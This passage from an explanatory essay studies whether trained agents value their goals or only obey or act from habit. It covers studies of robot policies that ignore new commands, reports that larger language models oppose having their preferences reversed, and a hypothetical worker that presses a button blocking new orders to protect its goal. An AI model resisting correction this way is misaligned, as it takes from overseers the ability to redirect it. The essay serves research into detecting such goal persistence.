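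To see how much commands mattered, Lian and colleagues hid them during training. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, a policy without language succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for one with language. They also tested on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In three of its four task groups, each scene is paired with one task, and the policy without language succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% with language.

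LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for ten tasks. If the ten are equally common, H(g | s) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that guessed the task would be right 10% of the time. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that removing language lowered success on LIBERO-Goal from 95.8% to 9.2%, close to the rate for guessing, and lowered it by at most 11.2 points on the other groups. On another benchmark, where every scene identifies its task, removing language slightly raised success.

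Those policies learned without commands, so they show only that the commands were unnecessary. A policy trained with commands might still use them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took three policies that had learned LIBERO's tasks with commands and then removed the commands.

| Policy | Success with the command | Success without it | Success without it on LIBERO-Goal |
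|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

All three learned from LIBERO's demonstrations, so the bound was about equally tight for each, yet π0 lost most of its performance and OpenVLA-OFT kept most. A low H(g | s) allows a network to ignore commands but does not force it to. The exact figures need some caution because an empty command is an unfamiliar input. On LIBERO-Object, where tasks differ in which object the arm must pick up, Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 scored 56.6% without language, while *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reported 22%.

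A changed command is a closer match to the manager that switches from "key" to "exit". Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives commands for other feasible tasks. It contains 50 tasks, and each policy attempted each task 50 times. These are averages over its four groups of tasks:

| Policy | Touched the commanded object | Completed the commanded task | Touched the trained object | Completed the trained task |
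|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

When the input held a different command, the robots still completed the old task, often quite skilfully. Some of the new tasks involved objects that the policies had never handled, so low completion rates on those tasks partly reflect a lack of skill. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by naming other objects that were visible, within reach and present in the training data. Four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The two policies tested on physical robots did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

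An image can make a robot move in the opposite direction from its command. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on short movements with commands such as moving an object to the left. The policy moved in the commanded direction 98% of the time with the usual image, but only 35% of the time with an image from a recording of the opposite movement, below the 50% expected from chance.

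In other results, policies followed new commands more often. *ManipScope* (2026) describes a test on LIBERO-Object in which the new command named the object in the scene's other target position. Two policies, one of them π0.5, moved that object first in 99% to 100% of runs. Within a LIBERO-Object task, objects shift by at most 1.9 cm between training recordings, so a policy can learn to link a command to a position. This may explain the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues, whose commands named each of the other objects in the scene, including those in positions from which the policy may not have been trained to move anything.

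Obedience also varied between scenes with the same bound on physical robots. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. Counting demonstrations, H(g | s) was about 0.53 bits in each scene. In a scene with three identical cups, most demonstrations used the middle cup, and the robot went for that cup in 8 of 10 trials when the command was to pick up the left one. In a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, most demonstrations used Coke, but the robot went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials when the command named Sprite or Fanta. Perhaps its earlier training had already taught it to tell drinks apart by name, so one demonstration of each was enough.

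### An end, or a response to a cue?

A robot that keeps picking up the old object might seem to want it. In 15 of their tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the policies had learned to pick up and kept the commands the same. Averaged over the three policies, the robot touched the commanded object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%. The success rate rose from 20% to 40%.

If the robots had been pursuing the old object as an end, in the functional sense, we might expect them to search for it when it was removed, or at least to stay hard to redirect. Instead they followed the command more often. Their pursuit of the object looks like a habit triggered by seeing it.

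Earlier tests by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, support the same conclusion. When told to pick up salad dressing that wasn't in the scene, the robot closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When a can of alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the robot picked up the soup. Neither action is a sensible way to get salad dressing. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that could put soup in a basket on command, but dropped the soup on the floor after they moved the basket five centimetres.

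There is a good case that the removal result reflects a preference rather than a reflex. Someone who prefers ice cream to vegetables will still eat the vegetables if there is no ice cream. Likewise, a robot that ranked the old object first and the commanded object second would become more obedient when the old one was taken away. Removal also leaves one fewer object to pick up by mistake. So the removal result alone doesn't show whether the robot lost the trigger for a reflex or an option it preferred.

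Moving the object is a better test than removing it, because an agent that wants an object has a reason to follow it to its new place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the commanded object with another one in the same scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six policies went almost exclusively to the old position, where a different object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. In at least those first five, the object did not guide the arm. They may still have pursued the position as an end. To test that, an experimenter would have to block the usual path and see whether the arm found another way to the same spot.

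Zhang and colleagues also kept the scene the same and changed the command. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the position for the scene's original task, as if the command had not changed. π0, a variant of it and usually π0.5 went to where the newly named object had stood during training. These policies responded to the new command, so their weights had fixed what it meant rather than which command to follow.

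This resembles Dayan and Hinton's view that an order's meaning is its influence on the worker's choices. If "pick up the butter" was always followed in training by a reach to one spot, then to the network the command means a reach to that spot. When someone moves the butter and the robot still reaches there, it is carrying out the current command as it learned it, even though it appears to be clinging to an old goal.

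Longer tasks give similarly ambiguous evidence. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the command mentioned only the apple, the robot often added the banana anyway. This might reflect a desire to finish the job, as it might in a person, but the sight of the apple on the tray could also trigger the next movement without any such goal, because in nearly every demonstration the robot reached for the banana just after the apple was on the tray.

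### What the remedies reveal about the cause

If commands lose their influence because the situation predicts them, pairing the same situation with more commands should restore that influence. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CAST* by adding counterfactual labels to recordings of robots. They asked a vision-language model what else the robot could have done at various moments, and a simpler policy generated movements to match each new command. At the junction, this would mean adding a made-up example of an "exit" order and a step through the door for every recording of a trip to the key, which would raise H(g | s) from 0.286 bits to nearly 1.

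In navigation tests, the policy with these extra labels outperformed a policy without them by 27%. When a robot arm had to choose among several objects, the labels doubled its success rate. When only one object was plausible, the two policies did about equally well, as the bound predicts, because the command then adds no information. The extra labels also increased the amount and variety of training data, so some of the gain may not come from the higher entropy. Human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual labels as accurate.

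The random relabelling that Nachum and colleagues tried on HIRO's worker also pairs one situation with many goals, although it helped only at first.

Leaving the command out of some training examples had the opposite effect. When Fang and colleagues did this at random, π0.5 touched the commanded object in 9.5% of trials on one group of tasks, down from 39.3%. The omissions had given the network more practice at acting without a command.

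Their main remedy, counterfactual action guidance, works on a policy that has already finished training. It computes one movement with the command, a_g, and another without it, a₀, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω (a_g − a₀)

At ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy. Setting ω = 1.5 raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the commanded object from 30.8% to 40.5%, without any change to the weights. Guidance can only amplify an effect that the command already has, so the command must still have been influencing π0.5's movements, but too weakly to override other influences. For OpenVLA-OFT the rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%, even with ω = 3, so guidance had much less to amplify. Taking a₀ from a separately trained network without language raised the rates further, to 46.3% for π0.5 and 11.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, but these results are harder to interpret because two separate networks can differ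 in more than their use of the command.

Lian and colleagues instead changed the training objective to favour actions from which an observer could work out the command. Their method raised average success on one set of four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Xu and colleagues compared it with π0.5 on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. It did better on one group of tasks with new commands, succeeding 48% of the time against 1% for π0.5, but worse on another group with moved objects, succeeding 4% of the time against 38%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the stronger dependence on language suppresses the visual information a robot needs to adapt. The two policies also differ in design, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

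A worker that always followed the word "key" and paid too little attention to where the key was would have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found both influences inside π0.5. The command can affect the arm by helping the network find the named object in the image, or through a direct connection to the part that produces movements. They blocked each route separately in 200 trials with moved objects, using a stricter count that excluded possibly lucky grasps. The unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times, compared with 64 times when they blocked the direct route and none when they blocked the route through the image.

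In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. The object was where it had been in training, so both routes led to the same place, and no test in those scenes could have revealed that one of them was tied to that position.

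## Behavioural tests, and what they can show

A behavioural test can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different behaviour, and on an ordinary errand they seldom do. A worker that passes the open door takes the same four steps east whether the cause is its input, its memory, its weights or an attachment to the key. To tell these causes apart, experimenters have to change something that would alter the worker's behaviour under some of these explanations but not others.

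### Six tests at the junction

In the key example, experimenters could make six changes:

- They write "exit" into the worker's goal input.
- They blank the input, so that it names no goal.
- They reset the worker's memory.
- They close the east corridor and open a side passage that reaches the key in eight steps.
- They hang a cord at the junction that delivers the key in one step. The worker has used cords to fetch other things, but never the key.
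- They install the button that blocks new orders and charge the worker for pressing it.

The table shows what we would expect a worker to do if its trip had only one cause. In the top row, the input is "key" unless the test changes it. In the next three rows, the input is "exit" or blank, because we only need those explanations once the worker has ignored a new order. The button is an exception, since experimenters offer it while the input is still "key".

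| Why the worker goes to the key | "Exit" in the input | Blank input | Memory reset | Corridor closed | Cord | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old goal in the input | Leaves | Stops seeking the key | Goes to the key | Takes the side passage | Pulls it | Depends on training |
| Copy in memory | Goes to the key | Goes to the key | Leaves | Takes the side passage | Pulls it | Depends on training |
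| Habit fixed in the weights | Goes to the key | Goes to the key | Goes to the key | Keeps trying the corridor | Ignores it | No reason to press |
| Key valued for its own sake | Goes to the key | Goes to the key | Depends on where it stores the goal | Takes the side passage | Pulls it | Presses if it foresees the new order |
| **What the test separates** | Input from the rest | Input from the rest | Memory from habit | Habit from the rest | Habit from the rest | Nothing by itself |

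The most useful first test is to write "exit" into the worker's input, so that the result doesn't depend on what the manager has noticed. If the worker leaves, its earlier trip was obedience to an outdated order. If it still walks east, like the robots on LIBERO-CF that completed the old task under a new command, experimenters should check that it can obey "exit" at all, for instance in a room with no key. They should also try another order, such as "window", because training may have taught the worker that "exit" means a trip to the key, in which case it is obeying the order as it learned it. If it also goes to the key when told "window", it must have some other reason.

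Behaviour under a blank input is harder to interpret. In FeUdal Networks, a blank would make the worker move at random even if training had given it a strong bias towards the key. In other designs, the network may never have received a blank in training, and that alone may explain any odd behaviour.

A memory reset erases the old order along with everything else the worker remembers, such as which corridors it has tried. If the worker gets lost afterwards, the test has failed. Experimenters therefore need to reset the memory of a worker on a genuine "key" errand, as a comparison, and confirm that it still arrives.

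The closed corridor and the cord both test for habit. Under the goal reward for the key, the side passage is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the cord is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A worker pursuing the key therefore has a reason to use either, while one that steps east out of habit does not. Psychologists make a similar distinction in maze experiments. *Place vs. Response Learning* contrasts rats that learn to make a particular turn, which researchers have traditionally regarded as a habit, with rats that use a mental map to reach a place.

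Obedient workers also pass these two tests. A worker with "key" left in its input will take the side passage to carry out its order. Flexible pursuit shows that the key is the worker's goal at that moment, but not whether that goal came from an order.

Repeated failure on these tests may also reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, navigate grid mazes written as text. They then changed each maze without making it harder, by mirroring it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, although in some runs of another test it went off course towards a useless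 key. The results for the altered mazes are evidence that the model wasn't just following a habit of moving in particular directions. But they fit obedience as well as valuing, because the model's instructions named the goal throughout.

The button test alone cannot show whether a worker values its goal or only carries it out. Depending on its learning target, a worker that only obeys may still give something up to keep its order, and a worker that values the key may not foresee that a new order would change what it does.

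The table's last two explanations also overlap, because a worker can store a valued goal in its weights. The habit row covers only a worker whose weights link certain sights to certain movements. If a worker's weights select the key as the goal whatever the order, and the worker then finds new routes to the key, it values the key in the functional sense.

To show that it values its goal, a worker would have to pass several tests together. With its memory cleared and "exit" or "window" in its input, it would still have to take the side passage or pull the cord. No copy of the old order would remain to explain this behaviour, and a habit of stepping east would not lead the worker through the side passage. The tests would miss a worker that stores a valued goal only in memory, because clearing the memory would erase the goal.

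### Holding one goal in place

Vezhnevets and colleagues came close to running the first of these tests when they gave the worker in FeUdal Networks a single goal for a whole episode of *Seaquest*, or for 200 steps in the water maze. The manager normally sets a goal at every step, so the fixed goal was in effect a stale one.

The worker behaved differently under each goal although its weights did not change, so keeping a goal in the input was enough to produce persistent behaviour. The trials also rule out an extreme form of the weights explanation, in which this worker's weights send it to the same place whatever its input.

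These tests show less about what happens when a goal changes, which is the case that matters for valuing. Vezhnevets and colleagues do not report how the worker behaved once they released the goal. Their evidence consists of pictures, such as maps of where the submarine spent an episode, with no measure of how closely the worker kept to each goal. Their goals are also directions, so the worker can never complete them. A submarine that stays near the surface may just be following something like "up" as far as the screen allows. Because this worker trained partly on task reward, the score may also have helped teach it to swim up for air.

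In a simple extension, experimenters could hold a goal for 200 steps, switch it, and count the steps until the worker's path turns. The old goal drops out of the worker's summed input after about ten steps. If the worker kept to the old path for much longer, experimenters could reset its recurrent memory at the switch in half of the runs. A quicker turn in those runs would suggest that memory caused the delay, while an equally slow turn would suggest that the weights did.

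### Devaluing the right thing

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal performs an action for the sake of its outcome. They make the outcome unpleasant in a separate setting, then see whether the animal still performs the action.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then taught one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others, whether they had received the two foods on separate days or in alternation within each session. Both groups had learned an aversion, so a general effect of illness could not explain the difference, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about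 equally strong.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains why the lever delivers nothing during the test. If it delivered pellets, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now has a bad result. Without them, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately: that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are unpleasant.

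Some rats keep pressing for pellets that they would refuse to eat, and psychologists call this a habit. Long training often produces a habit, but other factors matter too. In some set-ups, about 360 rewarded presses can create one. But in Bouton's laboratory, rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone still pressed less for devalued food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. With the same kind of tone, a habit did form if every tone brought a reward. Habits also weaken when experimenters test the rat in a different place. If the same is true of workers, tests in the original building will make their persistence look more general than it is.

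We could adapt this method by devaluing the exit. Suppose a fire starts outside the building, so that reaching the exit now gives a reward of −10 instead of 10. For the manager, the value of leaving at once falls from 9.5 to −10.5, and the value of fetching the key first falls from 8.7 to −11.3. For the worker, stepping east on the order "key" is worth 0.6 both before and after the fire, so if the order stays the same, the worker still fetches the key.

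A reward-blind worker ignores a fall in the value of the task because of how its designers trained it. It would do so whether it valued the key, was only obeying, or was acting from habit, so this behaviour is no evidence that it values the key.

In the rat experiment, food had rewarded the lever presses. The worker's equivalent is the key, so experimenters have to devalue the key. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates devaluation this way, by changing the reward for the food itself from 1 to −1. Experimenters could put the worker next to the key and let it learn that picking the key up now earns −1. They would then return the worker to the junction and switch off learning for the test, just as the psychologists withheld the food.

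The result would depend on how the worker learns. A worker that plans with a model of the building could work out that the trip is now worth −1 − 0.4 = −1.4, and stay away. A worker with a simple table of Q-values could not, because its value for the last step would fall from 0.9 to −1.1 but its value for stepping east at the junction would remain 0.6 until it practised the route again. It would therefore appear to act from habit, however much or little it had been trained. In a neural network, a change learned beside the key may also alter the estimates for the junction, because the same weights produce both. A worker with frozen weights and no other way to learn would again be insensitive by construction.

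Even in rats, the early steps of a sequence can be slow to reflect a devaluation. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*) trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Immediately afterwards, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar water. The next day, the first group performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as much.

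In another experiment, Balleine and colleagues let some rats taste the sugar water again after the illness and before the test. These rats performed the first action less often. The action had depended on the sugar's value all along, but the rats had to experience the new value before their behaviour changed. An observer who saw only the earlier result might have concluded that the rats pulled the chain for its own sake. The worker's first step east is also an early action in a sequence, so if the worker still took that step after the key was devalued, this would be similarly weak evidence that it values walking east.

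Devaluing the key, like closing the corridor, mainly distinguishes pursuing a goal from acting out of habit. An obedient worker whose order is "key" could also stop once the key earned −1. To learn more, experimenters would have to find a worker that still goes to the key when its input says "exit" and its memory is clear, and then devalue the key. If the worker stopped going, it had been going because of the key's value.

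### Means and ends in stated preferences

Language models offer another kind of test, because experimenters can ask them what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *Utility Engineering* to find out whether models treat some outcomes as means to others. A typical question described two states of the world and required the model to choose one. The researchers used many such choices to estimate a utility for each state, a number that represents how much the model prefers it.

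They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two possible starting states and two possible endings. Suppose one starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time. If a model gives the good ending a utility of 1 and the bad ending 0, and treats the starting states purely as means, their utilities should be

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

A utility of 0.95 for the better starting state would be too high. The model might value that state partly for its own sake, or its answers might be inconsistent.

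For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues found the rewards for the two endings that best explained all four utilities, and measured the remaining error. The error was substantially lower in larger models. As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. For example, working hard for a promotion made the promotion less likely. The error was then much higher, which shows that the method does not find a means-end pattern in every set of answers.

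The results suggest that larger models rank starting states by where they usually lead, which is evidence that they distinguish means from ends in their stated preferences. But the average error could be low even if a model had come to value one means for its own sake. A closer counterpart to the open door would be to tell the model that hard work no longer leads to promotion, and check whether its preference for hard work disappears. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also date from 2024 or earlier, and a model gives up nothing when it chooses between A and B.

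The same limitation applies to a test that resembles the button. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how much they liked futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that the models actively resist changes to their values. None of these models gave up anything, whereas the worker at the button would have to give up some reward to keep its goal.

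### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Experimenters who ran every test in the table might still disagree about what the worker wants, because behaviour depends on both an agent's goal and how it turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

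A worker that goes to the key whatever its order would fit all of these descriptions:

- It wants the key and plans well.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this walk whatever the reward.
- It wants to take each step that it in fact takes, and looks only one step ahead.
- It wants to avoid each of those steps, and always picks the action that it likes least.

More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. If we counted the contents of the worker's input and memory as part of the situation, their result would also cover the input and memory tests.

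Choosing the simplest description cannot settle even whether the worker seeks the key or is trying to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and by this measure the strange descriptions are simple too. If a sensible description already predicts each step, a program needs only a few more lines to define a reward for taking exactly those steps. A few more lines can also reverse both parts of a sensible description, so that the agent wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible.

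Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need some assumptions that do not come from behaviour, and they hope modest ones will be enough. They were writing about people, whose planning is mostly hidden and full of biases. Designers know much more about a worker, including that its training favoured actions with higher goal reward, which makes a planner that always picks the worst action very unlikely. But designers should not assume that the worker wants whatever brought it goal reward, because they are trying to find out whether it has acquired some other goal.

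The problem is also less serious if valuing is itself a pattern of behaviour, as it is on the functional account, because the tests check for that pattern directly. It is still uncertain whether the worker would behave the same way in untested situations.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict about such situations. They assume that an agent chooses what it believes is best, and that it correctly understands the effects of its choices in the environment where the observer has watched it. Even then, the observer may not know what the agent believes about a changed environment.

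We can apply their result to the whole agent in the key example. Call a trip a success if the agent gets out within ten steps. With the door open, leaving at once succeeds in five steps, and fetching the key first fails because it takes 13. Suppose the door was open on a share p of the trips, whichever choice the agent made. If someone now props the door open, the agent's expected advantage from leaving at once is at least

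P(open and success, if it leaves) + P(open and failure, if it fetches the key) − 1 = p + p − 1 = 2p − 1

If the door was open on 70% of trips, this minimum is 0.4, so the observer can rule out a trip to the key. At 40% the minimum is −0.2, and the observer cannot rule it out. The agent might believe that on days when the door would have been shut, forcing it open makes leaving slow and fetching the key quick. That belief would be strange, but the observed trips don't contradict it.

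This calculation assumes that the observer knows what the agent counts as success. If the agent has some other, unknown objective, the minimum drops to −1 and the observer cannot rule anything out. An assumption about how the agent's objective relates to the official measure can help. In one example, Bellot and colleagues assume that when the official measure records a success, the agent's own measure does too at least 90% of the time. Under that assumption, the minimum in the key example would be 0.9p − 1. This is below zero for every p, so the assumption alone is too weak to rule out the trip.

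Interventions narrow the range. If the observer props the door open and lets the agent learn what follows from each choice, the minimum for an agent with the official objective rises to 1, whatever p is. It also rises to 1 if the observer can assume that no hidden factor affects both the door and the success of the trip. But if the agent learns that something about the door has changed and not what, the minimum falls back to −1, because the agent could believe almost anything about the change.

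Experimenters who can design the environment may, in principle, be able to identify an agent's goal completely. Arghal and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Amin and Singh and list its assumptions: the agent sees the whole environment, always acts optimally for its goal, and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that these hold for agents built on language models. A small feudal worker may come closer to meeting them, since experimenters can let it see the whole building and rewrite its orders. Even for this worker, perfect generalisation is the hardest assumption to defend. If it walks to the key in a rebuilt corridor with an unfamiliar order, it may want the key, or it may have no better response to a situation unlike any in its training.

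## Evidence from inside the network

When behavioural tests leave several explanations open, experimenters can examine the worker's activations, the numbers its network computes in turning input into action. Suppose the manager has sent "exit", but the worker is still walking east and its activations still encode "key". This would not be enough to show that the worker values the key.

However, a worker that only carries out orders must encode its goal too. If it goes to the key on one order and to the exit on another, from the same spot and with the same view, something inside it must differ between the two cases. Suppose experimenters find the goal in 99% of workers that value it and in 98% of workers that merely obey. Finding it then multiplies the odds that a worker values its goal by 0.99/0.98, an increase of about 1%. Experimenters learn much more by studying what the encoded goal does.

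### Reading a goal and changing it

Experimenters could train a probe, like the one that Guo and colleagues used on language models, to read the worker's current order from its activations. A linear probe has a list of weights w for each possible order and computes

P(key) = e^(w_key · h) / (e^(w_key · h) + e^(w_exit · h) + …)

Here h is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the probe is accurate on new errands, the activations contain information about the order.

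The network may never use that information. Suppose a worker's memory consists of two numbers. The first, m₁, is 1 if the current order is "key" and −1 if it is "exit". The second, m₂, records the previous order in the same way. At the junction, the worker computes

preference for east over the door = 2m₁ + 0m₂

Probes can read both orders perfectly. But changing m₁ from 1 to −1 reverses the worker's preference, while the same change to m₂ has no effect on the worker. An old goal could stay in m₂ for the whole errand without affecting any step.

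Something similar happens in real networks. Grant and colleagues could tell from a robot policy's late layers, with over 99% accuracy, which type of instruction it had received, even though the instruction often made little difference to the robot's behaviour.

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, experimenters have to change the activations and watch the result. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe a standard method called activation patching. Experimenters run the network once with the original instruction and once with an altered one, and save the activations. They then repeat the altered run, but replace the activations at one layer with those from the original run:

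effect = M(altered run with the replacement) − M(altered run)

M is any measure of the output. For the worker, it could be the probability of stepping through the door.

The size of a change in activations is a poor guide to its effect. In GR00T N1.7, one of the two robot policies that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, replacing a word such as "left" with its opposite had some of the largest effects on the predicted movements but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. Wulff and Cangelosi measured only whether the instruction influenced the movement, not whether the robot interpreted it correctly.

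Patching can also mislead, because the combined activations may be unlike any that the network produces by itself. Grant and colleagues patched activations from a different task into the policy π0.5, and these were far outside the normal range for the new scene. The robot followed the other task's path in 99.6% of episodes. Random changes of the same size produced that path at about the chance rate, so the effect came from the content of the activations rather than from the disruption.

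### What an encoded goal would have to do

An obedient worker's encoded goal should change with its input. If it switches from "key" to "exit" soon after the manager changes the order, nothing inside the worker is preserving the old goal. If the activations barely change, the worker isn't taking in the new order. Wulff and Cangelosi distinguish this from a case where the activations change but the part of the network that produces movements uses only some of that change.

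If the old goal can still be read from the worker's activations, the next test is whether it still drives action. If it does, removing it should make the worker turn back from the corridor. Even then, the worker may just be carrying out a leftover order, so experimenters also need to check whether the same activations can guide it to the key by a new route. If they can, the worker should take the side passage when the corridor is closed.

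Grant and colleagues ran a test like this on a physical robot arm. With activations transplanted from another task, the arm performed that task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when they reversed the pair. They then moved the object the arm was meant to pick up, shifting it 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on air, so the transplanted activations did not help it adapt. Those activations came from a run with the object in its old place, so they may have included an outdated belief about its location as well as a fixed path.

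Experimenters could also check whether the encoded goal affects what the worker does to its own goal input. If erasing "key" from the activations stops the worker from pressing the button that blocks new orders, then the encoded goal was helping to cause the behavior that protects it. This would be better evidence of valuing in a worker like HIRO's or Director's, whose training gives it no incentive to press the button, than in one that loses reward whenever an order changes.

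### Goals in a model that predicts actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found goals inside networks that had never been given any. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured squares in a set order, in a small grid world and in a simulation of a four-legged ant robot. They trained networks to predict each agent's next action and next observation from what it had observed so far. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

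In the grid world, every task was a combination of four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in order. Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time from the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common subgoals. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the network processed more of the agent's movements. Some errors were probably unavoidable, since the first few steps of a walk may not show where the agent is going.

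Kobayashi and colleagues then used the encoded subgoals to control the network. They froze its weights and trained a separate matrix U for each subgoal, which changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + U e

When the researchers switched on the matrix for a subgoal, the network stopped predicting what an unknown agent would do and went to that subgoal. When they switched on the matrices in the right order, the networks completed new tasks at a high rate. The new grid task had twelve colours, twice as many as any task in the recordings, and combined the subgoals in a new order.

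The best layers for reading a subgoal differed from the best layers for changing it. Probes read it well from the middle of the network almost to its output, while the matrices changed it best near the middle. A likely reason is that the later layers turn the subgoal into individual moves, so a change near the output comes after most of the moves' computation has begun and much of it is done. A probe that finds "key" in a worker's last layers may therefore be reading a subgoal that can no longer have much effect on the worker's moves.

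These networks also show clearly that a network can encode a goal without valuing it. To predict an agent's next step, a network has to estimate where the agent is going. Similarly, someone can predict that a stranger at a bus stop will get on the bus without wanting to get on it themselves. The matrices make the network act on its encoded goal, but it still goes wherever the researchers choose, as an obedient worker would.

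In the next step, a second network learned to do the choosing. It reads the activations of the first network and produces a code z that determines which change to apply:

z(t) = β × new code + (1 − β) × z(t−1)

At β = 0 the old code stays in use, and at β = 1 the new one replaces it. Without any labels, the second network learned to switch codes almost exactly when the recorded agents changed subgoals. This worked only if the first network had finished training and its weights stayed fixed. When both networks trained together, the second usually switched only once, at the start.

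Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chose the codes, rewarding it only for completing a whole task. This produced a manager–worker agent whose worker learned by imitation and never received the task reward. The agent solved tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed. A network that explored one action at a time had about a one-in-a-million chance of success on those tasks.

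They also changed the ant's goal mid-run by inserting, at step 30, a code for "go to blue" collected in a different layout. The ant reached blue in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the code. In another test, the ant had to go from one colour to another that never followed it in the recordings, and inserting the code raised success from 10% to 24%. The code therefore had some effect in new layouts, unlike the activations that sent the robot arm to an empty spot.

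Most of these attempts still failed, but the failures are weak evidence that the ant was attached to its earlier goal. The recorded agents rarely turned back from one colour to go to another, so the network had little training on it. The codes also came from noisy random samples, and some may not have represented "go to blue" well.

### Making a place resemble the goal

A network can also encode how similar each place is to its goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that has a single goal and receives no reward from its environment. It learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each state s, scaled to length 1, so that states which tend to follow one another have similar lists. The similarity between a state and the goal g is

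ψ(s) · ψ(g)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, if training aligns the lists well enough, the agent acts as though this similarity were its reward. Before the agent finds the goal, training makes places it has already searched less similar to the goal, which encourages it to look elsewhere. Once the agent finds the goal, places along the successful route become more similar to the goal.

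They tested this in a four-room maze by changing the lists directly. In one experiment, they gave a patch of floor in the top-right room the same list as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often and frequently detoured to the patch, even on runs where it reached the real goal. In another experiment, they gave every state in one room the opposite list, −ψ(g). The agent avoided that room during and after training, and found other ways to the goal.

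Unlike a probe, these experiments show that the agent's internal similarity to the goal affects where it goes. The agent's ability to find other routes also makes a fixed habit of movement less likely. But the edited patch worked like a new reward during training, so the agent's learning favoured the detours. The agent was not going against its training to pursue something it had come to value.

The results also suggest another reason a worker ordered to "exit" might go to the key. Its network may encode the two places as nearly the same, in which case the worker is trying to reach the exit and getting it wrong. Experimenters could test this by making the two encodings less similar and seeing whether the worker then leaves through the door.

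### The maze network

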